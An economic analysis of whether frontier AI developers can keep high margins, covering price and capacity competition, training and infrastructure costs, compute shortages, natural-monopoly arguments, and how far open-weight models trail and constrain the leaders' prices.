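If A is sure that B will train, A does best to stay out, which leaves B with a monopoly. Price competition that eliminates margins can therefore also keep competitors out of the market. If the companies must decide without knowing each other's plans, the balanced strategy is for each to train with a probability of 75 percent, which makes the expected gain from training zero. Both then train 56 percent of the time, and when they do, customers get tokens at cost and investors lose $3 billion.

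AI companies compete this way again with every generation of models. Those that keep losing have to leave the market, merge, or stop training and sell what they have, and the survivors can then raise prices. *Power Couple?* (2026), a model of competition between AI developers, likewise ends in monopoly when the market is too small to support rivals. Some companies have already avoided the race. Brookings notes that Apple chose to use Google's models instead of spending hundreds of billions of dollars on its own.

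The market as a whole has become less concentrated so far. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* tracks the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to roughly 2,090 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent. The paper calls that moderately concentrated, but the 2023 US merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The paper also finds that a model with 10 percent higher training costs tends to be priced about 4 percent higher. Under pure Bertrand competition, past training costs would not affect prices. The finding isn't clear evidence against such competition, though, because models that cost more to train are often better and more expensive to run.

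Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe another way for profits to disappear. Even if inference is profitable, a developer has to spend the profit on its next model or fall behind. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the cost of frontier training has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or nearly 14-fold every three years. They compare developers to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI spent its scanner revenue on staying ahead and needed a rescue by 1980. On this account, developers keep nothing even if customers pay far more than marginal cost. Anthropic's 2026 results are inconclusive, since its second-quarter operating profit beat the $559 million it had forecast but it made a loss in the third quarter.

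Narayanan and Kapur expect that better models will stop requiring ever larger training runs. Inference will then make up most of a developer's costs, and several companies could survive with prices close to marginal cost. They wouldn't recover what they had already spent on training, but they wouldn't have to spend it again. So the prediction that many sellers will keep AI cheap depends on training becoming a small expense. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry* instead projects that a frontier training run will cost $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030.

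A glut of computing could push prices even below the $5 in the example. Suppose $1 of that pays for electricity and $4 for renting chips. Anthropic, for example, owes its big cloud suppliers a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. If a company with such a contract has idle chips, serving one more unit adds only $1 to its costs, so any price above $1 is better than no sale, just as an airline would rather discount a seat than leave it empty.

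### Does AI need $16 trillion a year?

Narayanan and Kapur conclude that AI companies couldn't survive on thin margins by selling enormous volumes. They start from projections that the industry will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in infrastructure by the early 2030s. Repaying $4 trillion over five years takes $800 billion a year. At a 5 percent net profit margin, the industry would need $16 trillion in annual revenue to earn that much. Repaying $8 trillion would require $32 trillion in annual revenue, about a quarter of the world's GDP.

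The multiplication is right, but the calculation counts the cost of infrastructure twice. Net profit is what remains after all expenses, including infrastructure, which is counted either as depreciation (the yearly share of an asset's cost that its owner deducts) or as rent to whoever owns the data center. An industry with a 5 percent net margin is therefore already paying for its chips. Airlines, whose thin margins Narayanan and Kapur use as a comparison, also calculate net profit after paying for their planes.

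The table corrects for this by treating infrastructure as an expense. It assumes that 50 percent of revenue goes to other costs, such as electricity and staff, and 5 percent is net profit, which leaves 45 percent for infrastructure.

| How the investment is repaid | Yearly revenue for $4tn | Yearly revenue for $8tn |
|---|---|---|
| From a 5% net margin, over five years | $16tn | $32tn |
| As an expense, over five years | $1.8tn | $3.6tn |
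| As an expense, over three years | $3.0tn | $5.9tn |

Even $1.8 trillion is more than 20 times Anthropic's sales rate in October. J.P. Morgan's much lower estimate, cited by Brookings, is that $650 billion a year would provide a 10 percent return on $5 trillion. That looks too optimistic, because even if investors received all of it, they would need about 15 years to get their money back with that return, and nothing would be left for electricity or new chips.

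How long chips last matters more here than the exact net margin. Companies spread the cost of their chips over five or six years, but Kshirsagar and Chen put the useful life at one to three years, because heavy use wears chips out and newer ones are much cheaper to run. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that rents in 2026 were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which came out in 2022. This suggests that the one-to-three-year estimate is too pessimistic, although a shortage would raise the value of any working chip. Buildings and power equipment last much longer than chips, and Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* cites a McKinsey projection that they account for about 40 percent of AI infrastructure spending, so the three-year row overstates the revenue needed. Some of the investment doesn't have to be recovered by selling tokens, since Meta, for instance, uses AI mostly within its own business.

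Even the corrected figure is out of reach for a company that sells at marginal cost, however much it sells.

### What happened to earlier builders

Narayanan and Kapur also compared AI with six industries that had to build expensive infrastructure before they could sell much: railroads, electricity, telecom, aviation, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. They found that the builders in the first four kept little of the value they created. American railroads returned about 15 percent a year on capital through 1860, but capacity later caught up with demand and many railroads went bankrupt. Telecom capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years around the late 1990s, prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. Airlines typically have net margins of 2 to 4 percent.

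Cloud computing and chip manufacturing are the exceptions, capital-heavy industries that have kept high margins. Cloud companies made it expensive for customers to leave, with services tied to their own platforms, fees for moving data out and contracts that commit customers to a level of spending. TSMC became nearly the only company that can make the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur conclude that a business with heavy capital costs can keep high margins only if it becomes more like software or its market becomes concentrated.

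Two exceptions out of six is a lot, and they are the two industries closest to AI. TSMC's history also resembles the training game above. As each generation of factories became more expensive, competitors such as GlobalFoundries gave up on the most advanced chips, and TSMC could charge well above cost. Narayanan and Kapur think this is unlikely to happen in AI because they expect several companies to remain at the frontier.

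Mihir Kshirsagar, a former antitrust litigator who directs Princeton's technology policy clinic, explains the railroad, electricity and telecom cases differently in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. He points out that all three industries consolidated after their busts. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railroad mileage. Owners that powerful might have taken much of what farmers gained from access to distant markets, but the law eventually made them charge reasonable rates based on weight and distance, whatever the crop was worth. State commissions similarly capped what electric companies could charge per kilowatt-hour.

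Narayanan and Kapur summarize this as the view that regulation was the main reason the owners captured so little value. Kshirsagar's article gives two further reasons: the owners couldn't see which customers were profiting most, and they had trouble entering their customers' businesses. A railroad knew how much grain it carried but not which farms were doing well, and running trains had taught it little about growing wheat. Telecom companies sold bandwidth to web startups without knowing which would succeed, and failed when they tried to compete with the startups themselves.

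Judging by his dates, competition and regulation seem to have mattered at different stages. Railroads consolidated after the Panic of 1873, but Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act only in 1887, and by his account it took nearly two more decades to become effective. Rate regulation therefore can't explain the earlier failures. It better explains what happened later, when regional electric monopolies had no rivals to hold their prices down. Aviation, which he doesn't discuss, supports Narayanan and Kapur, since American airlines' margins stayed thin after Congress deregulated fares in 1978. Infrastructure owners also may not have done badly in the first place. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* describes railroads as private empires that controlled markets and enriched their investors.

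The two explanations lead to similar forecasts for AI as long as several companies compete, but to opposite forecasts if most of them drop out. If competition kept earlier owners from capturing the gains, buyers of AI are safe while rivals remain. If regulation was needed, a few surviving AI companies could capture gains that the railroads eventually could not, because no commission caps the price of a token. Kshirsagar argues that the other two limits are also missing. Companies that run AI models can see from usage which of their customers' applications are succeeding, and they already sell applications of their own.

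He also doubts that a crash would help newcomers much. Telecom companies laid fiber in the 1990s that is still largely in use, long after many of them went bankrupt, whereas a failed data center would leave behind aging chips. But model weights don't wear out, and Kshirsagar suggests that published weights could do for AI what the abandoned fiber did for the internet.

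## Why might a few companies keep high margins?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei doesn't expect AI companies to compete their profits away. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said AI would have three or perhaps four serious competitors, as cloud computing does, because training frontier models takes so much capital and skill. He argued that a newcomer with $100 billion to spend would still be betting that it could match everything the leaders have learned, and that its entry would lower the profits that attracted it. He added that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, for example in style and in the kinds of coding they do well. He expected the market to settle into a Cournot equilibrium, with margins that are "not astronomical, but they're not zero".

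### Profitable models, unprofitable companies

Dwarkesh Patel objected that there were already three leading companies and that they were losing money. Amodei replied with illustrative figures. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train last year. This year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, a gross margin of 75 percent. The model has made $2 billion over its life. But the company is also spending $10 billion this year to train the next model, so it loses $7 billion.

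The company loses money only because its training costs grow so fast. If the next model cost $3 billion, it would break even. If training stayed at $1 billion, it would make $2 billion every year. Amodei expects training costs to grow more slowly, because computing can't keep tripling every year in an economy that he forecasts might grow 10 to 20 percent.

He also described what a mature company might look like. It spends $100 billion a year on computing, half for training and half for serving customers. It earns $150 billion in revenue from serving customers, which leaves $50 billion before other expenses. In this model, a developer covers its computing bill if its gross margin, here 67 percent, exceeds the share of computing spending that goes to training, here 50 percent.

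Anthropic's real gross margin may be higher than in either example. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites a November 17 amendment to Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company reported $33.2 billion in revenue between January and September 2026 and $4.8 billion in direct costs, a gross margin of about 85 percent. One analyst gets about 65 percent by also including cloud partners' fees and computing for free users as costs.

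Dwarkesh Patel mainly objected that these margins last only while a company stays ahead. He argued that a developer that stopped training would have perhaps two good months and then lose its margin, because what it can charge depends on how good the alternatives are. The profits Amodei described would therefore require progress to continue forever. Amodei disagreed and pointed again to the cost of entry.

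Patel's argument seems stronger in this exchange. A new cloud provider has to build data centers no matter when it enters the market, but matching a two-year-old AI model costs much less than developing the original did, because methods spread and chips improve. Nicolas finds that Anthropic and OpenAI typically release a new leading model every eight weeks, while the best open-weight models trail by about four months. If the releases stopped, that lead would disappear within months. Entry costs still protect the leaders because a newcomer has to pay for a whole series of models, but the leaders also have to keep paying to develop new ones.

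### What three sellers can charge

In a model the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, a few companies each choose how much to produce, and the price is whatever sells the total. A company that produces one more unit earns the market price on that unit but slightly lowers the price of everything else it sells. A company with a large share of the market loses more from the lower price, so it limits its production.

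Let P be the price, c the cost of one more unit, q the company's output and Q the output of all companies together. The company expands until the extra revenue equals the extra cost:

P + q × (dP/dQ) = c

The term dP/dQ is negative, because more output lowers the price. Moving the terms around and dividing by P gives:

(P − c)/P = (q/Q) × [−(Q/P) × (dP/dQ)]

The fraction q/Q is the company's market share, which is 1 divided by the number of firms if they are all the same size. The part in square brackets is 1 divided by the price elasticity of demand. So:

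(price − cost)/price = 1/(number of firms × demand elasticity)

Suppose the elasticity of demand is 1.1, so a small price cut raises total spending slightly. Three equal firms then have a margin of 1/3.3, or about 30 percent. If a million tokens cost $5 to supply, customers pay $7.17.

| Equal firms | Margin if elasticity is 1.1 | Margin if elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 50% |
| 2 | 45% | 25% |
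| 3 | 30% | 17% |
| 4 | 23% | 13% |
| 10 | 9% | 5% |

Cournot competition among three firms can therefore explain a margin above zero, but not the 75 percent in Amodei's example. With an elasticity of 1.1, a 75 percent margin would require about 1.2 firms. With three firms, it would require an elasticity of 0.44, meaning that a 1 percent price cut would raise usage by only about 0.44 percent. That seems inconsistent with how fast usage has grown as prices fell.

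Differentiation could raise margins. If a company's customers don't regard other models as close substitutes, it can set its price almost like a monopolist. The formula then applies with one firm, so the margin is 1 divided by the elasticity of demand for that company's own model. A 75 percent margin requires an elasticity of 1.33, meaning that a 1 percent price increase would reduce the quantity sold by only 1.33 percent. If customers switch more readily and the elasticity is 4, the margin falls to 25 percent. Ramp's customers paid Anthropic nearly twice as much per token as they paid OpenAI, which suggests that some of them don't switch readily.

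### Capacity first, prices later

In Cournot's model, companies bring their output to market and the price adjusts until everything sells, but the model doesn't explain how this happens when nobody sets a price. *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) fills this gap with a two-stage game. Two companies first decide independently how much capacity to build. Each then learns what the other has built, and they compete on price as in Bertrand's model, except that neither can sell more than its capacity, and they end up at Cournot's price.

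Suppose customers will buy Q units at a price of $20 − Q, and each unit of capacity costs $5. Under Bertrand competition, the price falls to $5. In the two-stage game, two companies each build 5 units and charge $10. A company that charged less would attract customers it couldn't serve. A company that charged $11 would sell 4 units and take in $44 instead of $50. If a company built a sixth unit, the price would fall to $9 and its revenue would rise from $50 to $54, a gain of $4 that doesn't cover the unit's $5 cost. Prices collapse only if the companies have overbuilt. If each had more than 20 units, either one could serve every customer, and they would undercut each other until the price covered none of the cost of building.

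AI companies also commit to capacity before they know what demand will be, sometimes many years before. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that a developer first chooses its total computing capacity, and that demand then determines how much is left for research. He concluded that developers profit when they underestimate demand and lose money when they overestimate it.

The Cournot example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose three companies with a full cost of $5 have built capacity expecting to sell at $7.17, given a demand elasticity of 1.1. Demand then differs from what they expected, and they can't change their capacity.

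| Demand compared with forecast | Price | Margin over full cost |
|---|---|---|
| Half | $3.82 | −31% |
| As expected | $7.17 | 30% |
| Double | $13.47 | 63% |
| Triple | $19.48 | 74% |

A shortage can thus produce Amodei's 75 percent margin without any differentiation. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so demand plausibly exceeded what the industry had built for. But the table also shows how quickly the margin would disappear if the companies built too much.

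The theory has limits. Kreps and Scheinkman assumed that the cheaper seller first serves the customers willing to pay the most, and warned that this assumption matters. Roerade notes in a thesis that Davidson and Deneckere (1986) found that prices tend to be lower than in Cournot's model. However, *On the Relationship Between Quantity Precommitment and Cournot Games* extends the link between the two models to companies with different products, under certain conditions.

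A bigger problem for AI is that the capacity to serve customers isn't really fixed. In the interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, later in 2026, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that developers typically use 60 percent of their computing for research and training and 40 percent to serve customers. A developer could therefore serve two and a half times as many requests by pausing research and training. Better software also gets more tokens out of the same chips. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports that three software improvements raised one Nvidia chip's output from about 1,000 to about 14,000 tokens per second in SemiAnalysis's tests. Long-term contracts limit how many chips a company has, but the company can still sell more tokens from those chips, so companies have more room to undercut each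 other than their contracts suggest.

### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A growing market usually has room for more companies. Sutton (1991), in *Sunk costs and market structure*, explained why some markets stay concentrated however large they get. A sunk cost is money that a company can't recover if it leaves the market. Technology determines some sunk costs, such as the cost of the smallest efficient factory. Others, such as advertising and research, are endogenous, which means that companies choose them as a way of competing. As the market grows, gaining share becomes more valuable, so companies spend more on quality and newcomers have to match that spending.

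In a simple example, five equal companies share a $100 billion market, so each has $20 billion of revenue. With a demand elasticity of 1, the Cournot formula gives each company a 20 percent margin, or $4 billion, which just covers the cost of a model that takes $4 billion a year to train. The table shows what happens if the market quadruples.

| Size of market | Training cost per company | Companies that can break even |
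|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $4bn | 5 |
| $400bn | $4bn | 10 |
| $400bn | $16bn | 5 |
| $400bn | $44bn | 3 |

Sutton's logic applies if many buyers will pay for a better model, because each company then gains by outspending the others. If most buyers are content with last year's model, extra research wins few customers and more sellers enter as the market grows. AI seems to have both kinds of buyer, which would explain why dozens of developers sell ordinary models while only a few compete at the frontier. High research spending in a concentrated market doesn't prove that the spending caused the concentration, since competition determines both. *The Biotechnology Sector* makes this point about seed and biotech companies. Buyers may benefit from the higher spending, because it funds better models.

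Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, predicted a strong tendency toward natural monopoly at the frontier and intense competition among less advanced models. They argued that a single producer would in principle be most efficient, because it would avoid duplicating training. OpenAI was well ahead at the time, but a year later its lead had mostly gone. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 16 developers whose models surpassed the original GPT-4. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, and prices seemed barely to cover the cost of serving customers.

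They responded by making the argument more conditional. Rising training costs shrink the number of companies that a market of a given size can support, but better models also enlarge the market, and they thought it unclear whether costs or the market would grow faster. Their 2025 version still says that economies of scale may lead to more concentration. They compare AI to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where years of losses ended with only one or a few companies surviving. Two of the forces that concentrated those markets, economies of scale and customers' inertia, are also present in AI. Network effects are much weaker, because one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. User data improves models somewhat, but it isn't the main source of progress.

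By the strict definition, frontier AI does look like a natural monopoly. Suppose three companies each match Amodei's example and spend $50 billion on training and $50 billion on serving customers. A single company could serve the same customers for $200 billion instead of $300 billion, because it would train one model instead of three. But customers would benefit only if something kept it from charging a monopoly price. At a demand elasticity of 1.1, a monopolist's margin would be 91 percent, compared with 30 percent with three competitors. Some of the duplicated spending is also useful, because the three models have different strengths. And a company without rivals would have less reason to spend $50 billion a year on improvements.

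The market has supported several companies so far. OpenAI's share fell for three years, but sales didn't spread evenly among sellers. According to Nicolas, Anthropic and OpenAI together took 86 percent of corporate spending on AI in late 2026, up from 67 percent a year earlier. This looks more like Sutton's persistent oligopoly than a natural monopoly.

### Who profits from the shortage?

Nishball and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued in May 2026 that competition would not eliminate developers' profits. They think the best model keeps its pricing power because cheaper ones are noticeably worse at serious office work. They also point out that no developer has enough computing to serve the whole market, so none gains much by undercutting. They believe Anthropic's margin on its Opus models rose even though it cut their price by two thirds in November 2025, because its costs fell even faster.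 On some work, Nvidia's newest systems produced up to 32 times as many tokens per chip as its H100s and cost about 70 percent more. SemiAnalysis expects computing to stay scarce through at least 2027, according to a summary published by the economist Brad DeLong.

Their view of what customers will pay is based partly on their own firm, which was spending nearly $11 million a year on Claude. Its token bill was about 30 percent of what it paid its staff, and few companies spend close to that share. OpenAI and Anthropic also cut many prices in August and September, despite the shortage. Prices for the most expensive models stayed the same, so the argument has held up better for those models than for cheaper ones.

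Dylan Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable computing by the end of 2028. The industry measures computing by the electric power it draws. A megawatt usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year, and Patel says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt that serves customers. Companies that earn less per megawatt can't bid as much for computing. He estimates that the two developers are taking about 30 percent of the computing added in 2026 and will take 40 to 50 percent in 2027.

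Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies together had only 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they start at 20 percent and quadruple their computing every year while the world's triples, which brings their share to about 47 percent by the end of 2028, close to Patel's forecast. Epoch AI doubts that such growth could continue for long after that unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. Patel says safety concerns may also slow the two companies, because both had held back their strongest models, which lets competitors catch up with the ones they sell.

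The gap between a cost of $13 million and revenue of $50 million gives suppliers an obvious reason to charge more. SpaceX, which had built data centers without signing up customers first, rented out computing for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. The table shows how such rents would affect a developer that earns $50 million on each megawatt that serves customers and uses 60 percent of its computing for research and training.

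| Yearly rent per megawatt | Gross margin on serving customers | Left per megawatt of all computing |
|---|---|---|
| $13m | 74% | $7m |
| $20m | 60% | $0 |
| $25m | 50% | −$5m |
| $40m | 20% | −$20m |

A developer can afford to rent some extra capacity at $40 million if it uses all of that capacity to serve customers, but it could not pay that rate for all its capacity. Even at $20 million, renting all its capacity would take all its revenue, although its gross margin would still look excellent.

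Patel expects most computing to cost less than $20 million per megawatt until at least the end of 2027. Most builders have to borrow, and lenders want a signed customer first, which gives AI developers, as the customers, a strong bargaining position. He thinks suppliers will raise their prices at different speeds. Memory makers had already raised theirs sixfold in the year to May 2026, according to Nishball and colleagues, while Nvidia and TSMC had barely raised theirs.

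Garicano and Saa-Requejo think Nvidia and TSMC are deliberately keeping prices down so that the market grows and they can collect more later. Nishball and colleagues call TSMC's restraint a strategic error. Either way, part of developers' current margin depends on suppliers charging less than they could, and they may still raise prices. Long contracts at today's prices protect developers from increases for a while. The contracts also protect them from newcomers, because Nvidia and the big cloud companies have reserved years of chip and memory production.

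The shortage may also end. Dwarkesh Patel calculated that $6 billion of chip factory investment can produce a gigawatt of AI chips every year, and that each gigawatt earns about $100 billion a year in AI revenue. Because each year's chips keep earning, the factory's output would bring in $1.5 trillion over five years. Much of that would go to power, buildings and research, but even a small part would be a huge return and should attract a lot of investment. Dylan Patel answered that higher demand takes years to reach every supplier. Chipmakers need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which needs mirrors from Carl Zeiss, and Zeiss had only recently accepted that it would have to supply enough for 100 machines a year by 2030. He expects the industry to add 30 gigawatts of computing in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. Shortages could well last until 2028 if demand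 keeps growing, but profits this large make a permanent shortage unlikely.

### When AI does the research

AI that automates AI research could strengthen the leaders or undo their advantage. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer with better internal models makes faster progress on its next model. As long as further progress doesn't become much harder, the leader extends its lead and may end up with a monopoly.

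Amodei raised a counterargument to his own case. If models can build models, the ability to make them might spread through the whole economy. He thought this would turn everything, including AI, into a commodity at once, but only long after AI reached the level of human genius. Dwarkesh Patel suspected that AI would be especially hard to protect, because AI research depends heavily on raw intelligence, which would then be plentiful, and because few technologies spread as quickly as improvements in AI methods.

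Suppose competitors are six months behind the leader, and automation makes the leader's research three times as fast. If they stay six months behind, the gap in ability grows to what used to be 18 months of progress. If the same tools speed up their research too, they trail by only two months and the gap in ability stays the same. The leader's market power therefore depends on whether competitors get equally good tools.

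Whether automating AI research helps the leading companies keep high margins depends partly on what limits that research. If the main constraint is a shortage of brilliant researchers, automation helps newcomers, who can rent as many artificial ones as they can afford. If it is computing power for experiments, automation makes that computing power more valuable and favors the companies that have the most. Dylan Patel estimates that research experiments already use half of a leading developer's computing power, while final training runs use only about a tenth.

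So far, large advantages in computing haven't produced equally large leads. Patel estimates that most leading Chinese developers have 100 to 200 megawatts in total and that Anthropic will have more than 5,000 by the end of 2026, yet he says the Chinese models are not that far behind. This suggests that knowledge spreads well, but competitors have been able to study and use the leaders' models soon after they were finished. They would lose that opportunity if Anthropic or OpenAI did its research with unreleased models. Automating research therefore seems likely to widen the lead at first, while computing is scarce and companies keep their best research models to themselves. It would spread the know-how later if computing became plentiful and comparable models went on sale.

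Another limit, according to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, is that much of the data that would help a model improve at a particular job sits on customers' servers, and contracts usually forbid developers from training on it. They see coding as a possible exception.

A developer with a wider lead might keep more of its computing for itself instead of charging more for tokens. Patel says the trading firm Jane Street, for example, earns far more from AI than it pays for it. But Anthropic would have little reason to sell Jane Street the use of a megawatt if it could earn more by using that megawatt for its own research. Patel expects developers to shift computing away from customers for this reason, and believes they have already begun.

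## How do open-weight and cheaper models limit what the leaders can charge?

Even a developer with a lasting lead has to set its prices in a market full of cheaper models that are nearly as good. Economists analyze this as a dominant group facing a competitive fringe. The dominant group is large enough to influence the market price, while the smaller sellers in the fringe take that price as given and sell whatever is profitable. In AI, the dominant group is Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably Google. Much of the fringe sells open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run.

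Open weights make fringe competitors a bigger threat than ordinary competitors would be. A company that hosts a model someone else trained has no training cost to recover, so it can survive on a price barely above marginal cost.

### What fewer mistakes are worth

A buyer choosing between two models cares about the price of a task and about the cost of failures. The most a leader can charge per task is therefore:

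rival's price + (rival's failure rate − leader's failure rate) × cost of a failure

Suppose the leader's model fails at 5 percent of tasks and the rival's at 15 percent. A bank uses AI to repair its payment software, and each failure costs it $40 of an engineer's time. Over 100 tasks, the leader's model avoids ten failures and saves the bank $400, so the bank will pay up to $4 more per task. An online shop uses AI to sort customer reviews, where each failure costs 50 cents, so the shop will pay at most 5 cents more per task.

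If each task takes 200,000 output tokens, the bank's $4 per task works out to $20 per million tokens, and the shop's 5 cents works out to 25 cents per million. Claude Opus 4.6 costs nearly $24 more per million than MiniMax M2.5, so paying the difference would make sense only for buyers whose failures cost more than about $48 each.

The premium for a given task shrinks as both models improve. If the failure rates fall to 1 and 3 percent, the bank will pay only 80 cents more. But companies also give better models longer tasks, in which small differences in failure rate add up. Suppose a task has 20 steps and all must succeed. A model that fails at 1 percent of steps completes 82 percent of the tasks, and one that fails at 3 percent completes 54 percent. If a failed task costs $40, the better model is worth about $11 more per task.

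A leader that has to charge everyone the same price may prefer to lose the shop's business. Suppose the rival charges 50 cents per task, the leader's cost is 30 cents per task, the bank has 100 tasks and the shop has 1,000. At $4.50, the leader sells only to the bank and makes $420. At 55 cents, it sells to both and makes $275. It can make more by also selling the shop a weaker model at a low price, as long as the bank doesn't switch to that model too. This gives OpenAI one reason to sell a cheap model like Luna alongside its best one.

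All this assumes that the fringe can serve everyone who wants to switch. If it can't, the leaders can charge more. In the textbook version of the model, all sellers offer the same product, the leaders act together, and their margin is:

(price − cost)/price = s / [ε + (1 − s) × η]

Here s is the leaders' share of sales and ε is the price elasticity of total demand. η is the fringe's supply elasticity, the percentage by which the fringe expands its output when the price rises by 1 percent. The table uses assumed values of 80 percent for s and 1.1 for ε.

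| Fringe's response to a 1% higher price | Leaders' margin |
|---|---|
| Can't expand | 73% |
| Sells 1% more | 62% |
| Sells 5% more | 38% |
| Sells 20% more | 16% |

When Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions in July 2026, its situation was close to the one in the table's first row. A shortage of computing capacity thus protects the leaders from open models as well as from each other. If the leaders do compete with each other, their real margins will be lower than those in the table.

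### How far behind are open models?

By one public measure, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier in early December 2026. Raschka (2026) took open-weight models' scores on an Artificial Analysis index and looked up when a closed model first reached each one, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

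Many buyers seem unwilling to use Chinese models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, reports that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones with the same performance for their size. For these buyers, the relevant figure is the American one, which puts open models six months behind the leaders instead of three.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a much larger gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek reported that this Chinese open model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

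The two estimates differ mainly because they rest on different tests. On three math contests with public problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 96 or 97 percent, within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can train on public problems, deliberately or by accident, so public tests tend to overstate their models' ability.

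CAISI also combined its tests into a single scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 by 460 points, so its odds are about 14 times as good. If GPT-5.5 solves a certain kind of task 95 percent of the time, DeepSeek V4 should solve it about 57 percent of the time. If each failure costs the bank $40, the bank would pay $15 more per task for GPT-5.5.

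CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American AI to succeed, and outsiders can't check a private test. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and independent researchers found a similar pattern. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the team behind a private coding test called WeirdML, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. According to the analysis, the private figure may be too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, which sometimes serve them badly. CAISI avoided that problem by running DeepSeek V4 itself.

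Later tests also found gaps of about half a year. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the Chinese model, released in June, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In cybersecurity, the best open model was 6 to 7 months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a British and American test, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent.

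It is unclear whether the gap is closing. On the index that Raschka used, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. But the average lag measured by Epoch AI rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and the 17-benchmark analysis found that the gap had been growing since DeepSeek-R1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into early chatbots, reasoning models and agents. In each new era, open developers matched the first closed model of that kind in half the time it had taken them in the previous era. Open developers may well be getting faster at copying each breakthrough while the leaders also move on faster.

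A reasonable estimate is that in late 2026 open-weight models trail the leaders by three to four months on public tests and by at least six on tests that developers can't practice for. How much buyers will pay for that lead depends on the task. An eight-month lead is worth almost nothing on school-level math, but on long programming jobs it can be worth more than the whole price of the tokens.

### Cheaper, but by how much?

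Comparing open models with the leaders' best models exaggerates how cheap the open ones are. MiniMax M2.5 was far cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6 but also much weaker. The price gap is smaller between models of similar ability, such as Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8, where it is 40 percent. GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as its American competitors, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

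In the most careful comparison, CAISI looked for an American model similar to DeepSeek V4 in ability and price, and found only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek charged less per million output tokens ($3.48 against OpenAI's $4.50) but more per million new input tokens ($1.74 against $0.75). On tasks both models solved, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. At this level of quality, OpenAI was already charging roughly what DeepSeek charged.

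There is much less data on usage. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. OpenAI's volume may have grown a lot in those months, but the comparison shows that open models are no longer a niche. Anthropic and OpenAI still took most corporate spending on AI. Open models can have a large share of usage and a small share of spending because they are cheap. If they handled half of all tokens at a tenth of the leaders' price, they would collect only 9 percent of the money.

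The analyst Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15* that open models don't need to win market share to set the price. Theory supports this, because if OpenAI prices a model just below the point where customers would switch to an open one, they stay, and the open model restrains the price without selling anything. A low market share is therefore weak evidence that open models don't matter, and price changes are better evidence. In 2026 OpenAI cut Luna's price steeply, while the price of Anthropic's most expensive model didn't change. We would expect this if open models limit the price of ordinary work but have little effect on the price of the hardest work, although falling costs could explain part of the cut.

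### Why give a model away?

A company can profit from publishing a model if it sells a complement, which is something people use together with the model. Cheaper models help a company that sells chips, just as cheaper printers help a company that sells ink. If Nvidia spends $1.5 billion on an open model and keeps 70 cents of each dollar of chip sales, the model must lead to about $2.1 billion in extra chip sales to recover its cost.

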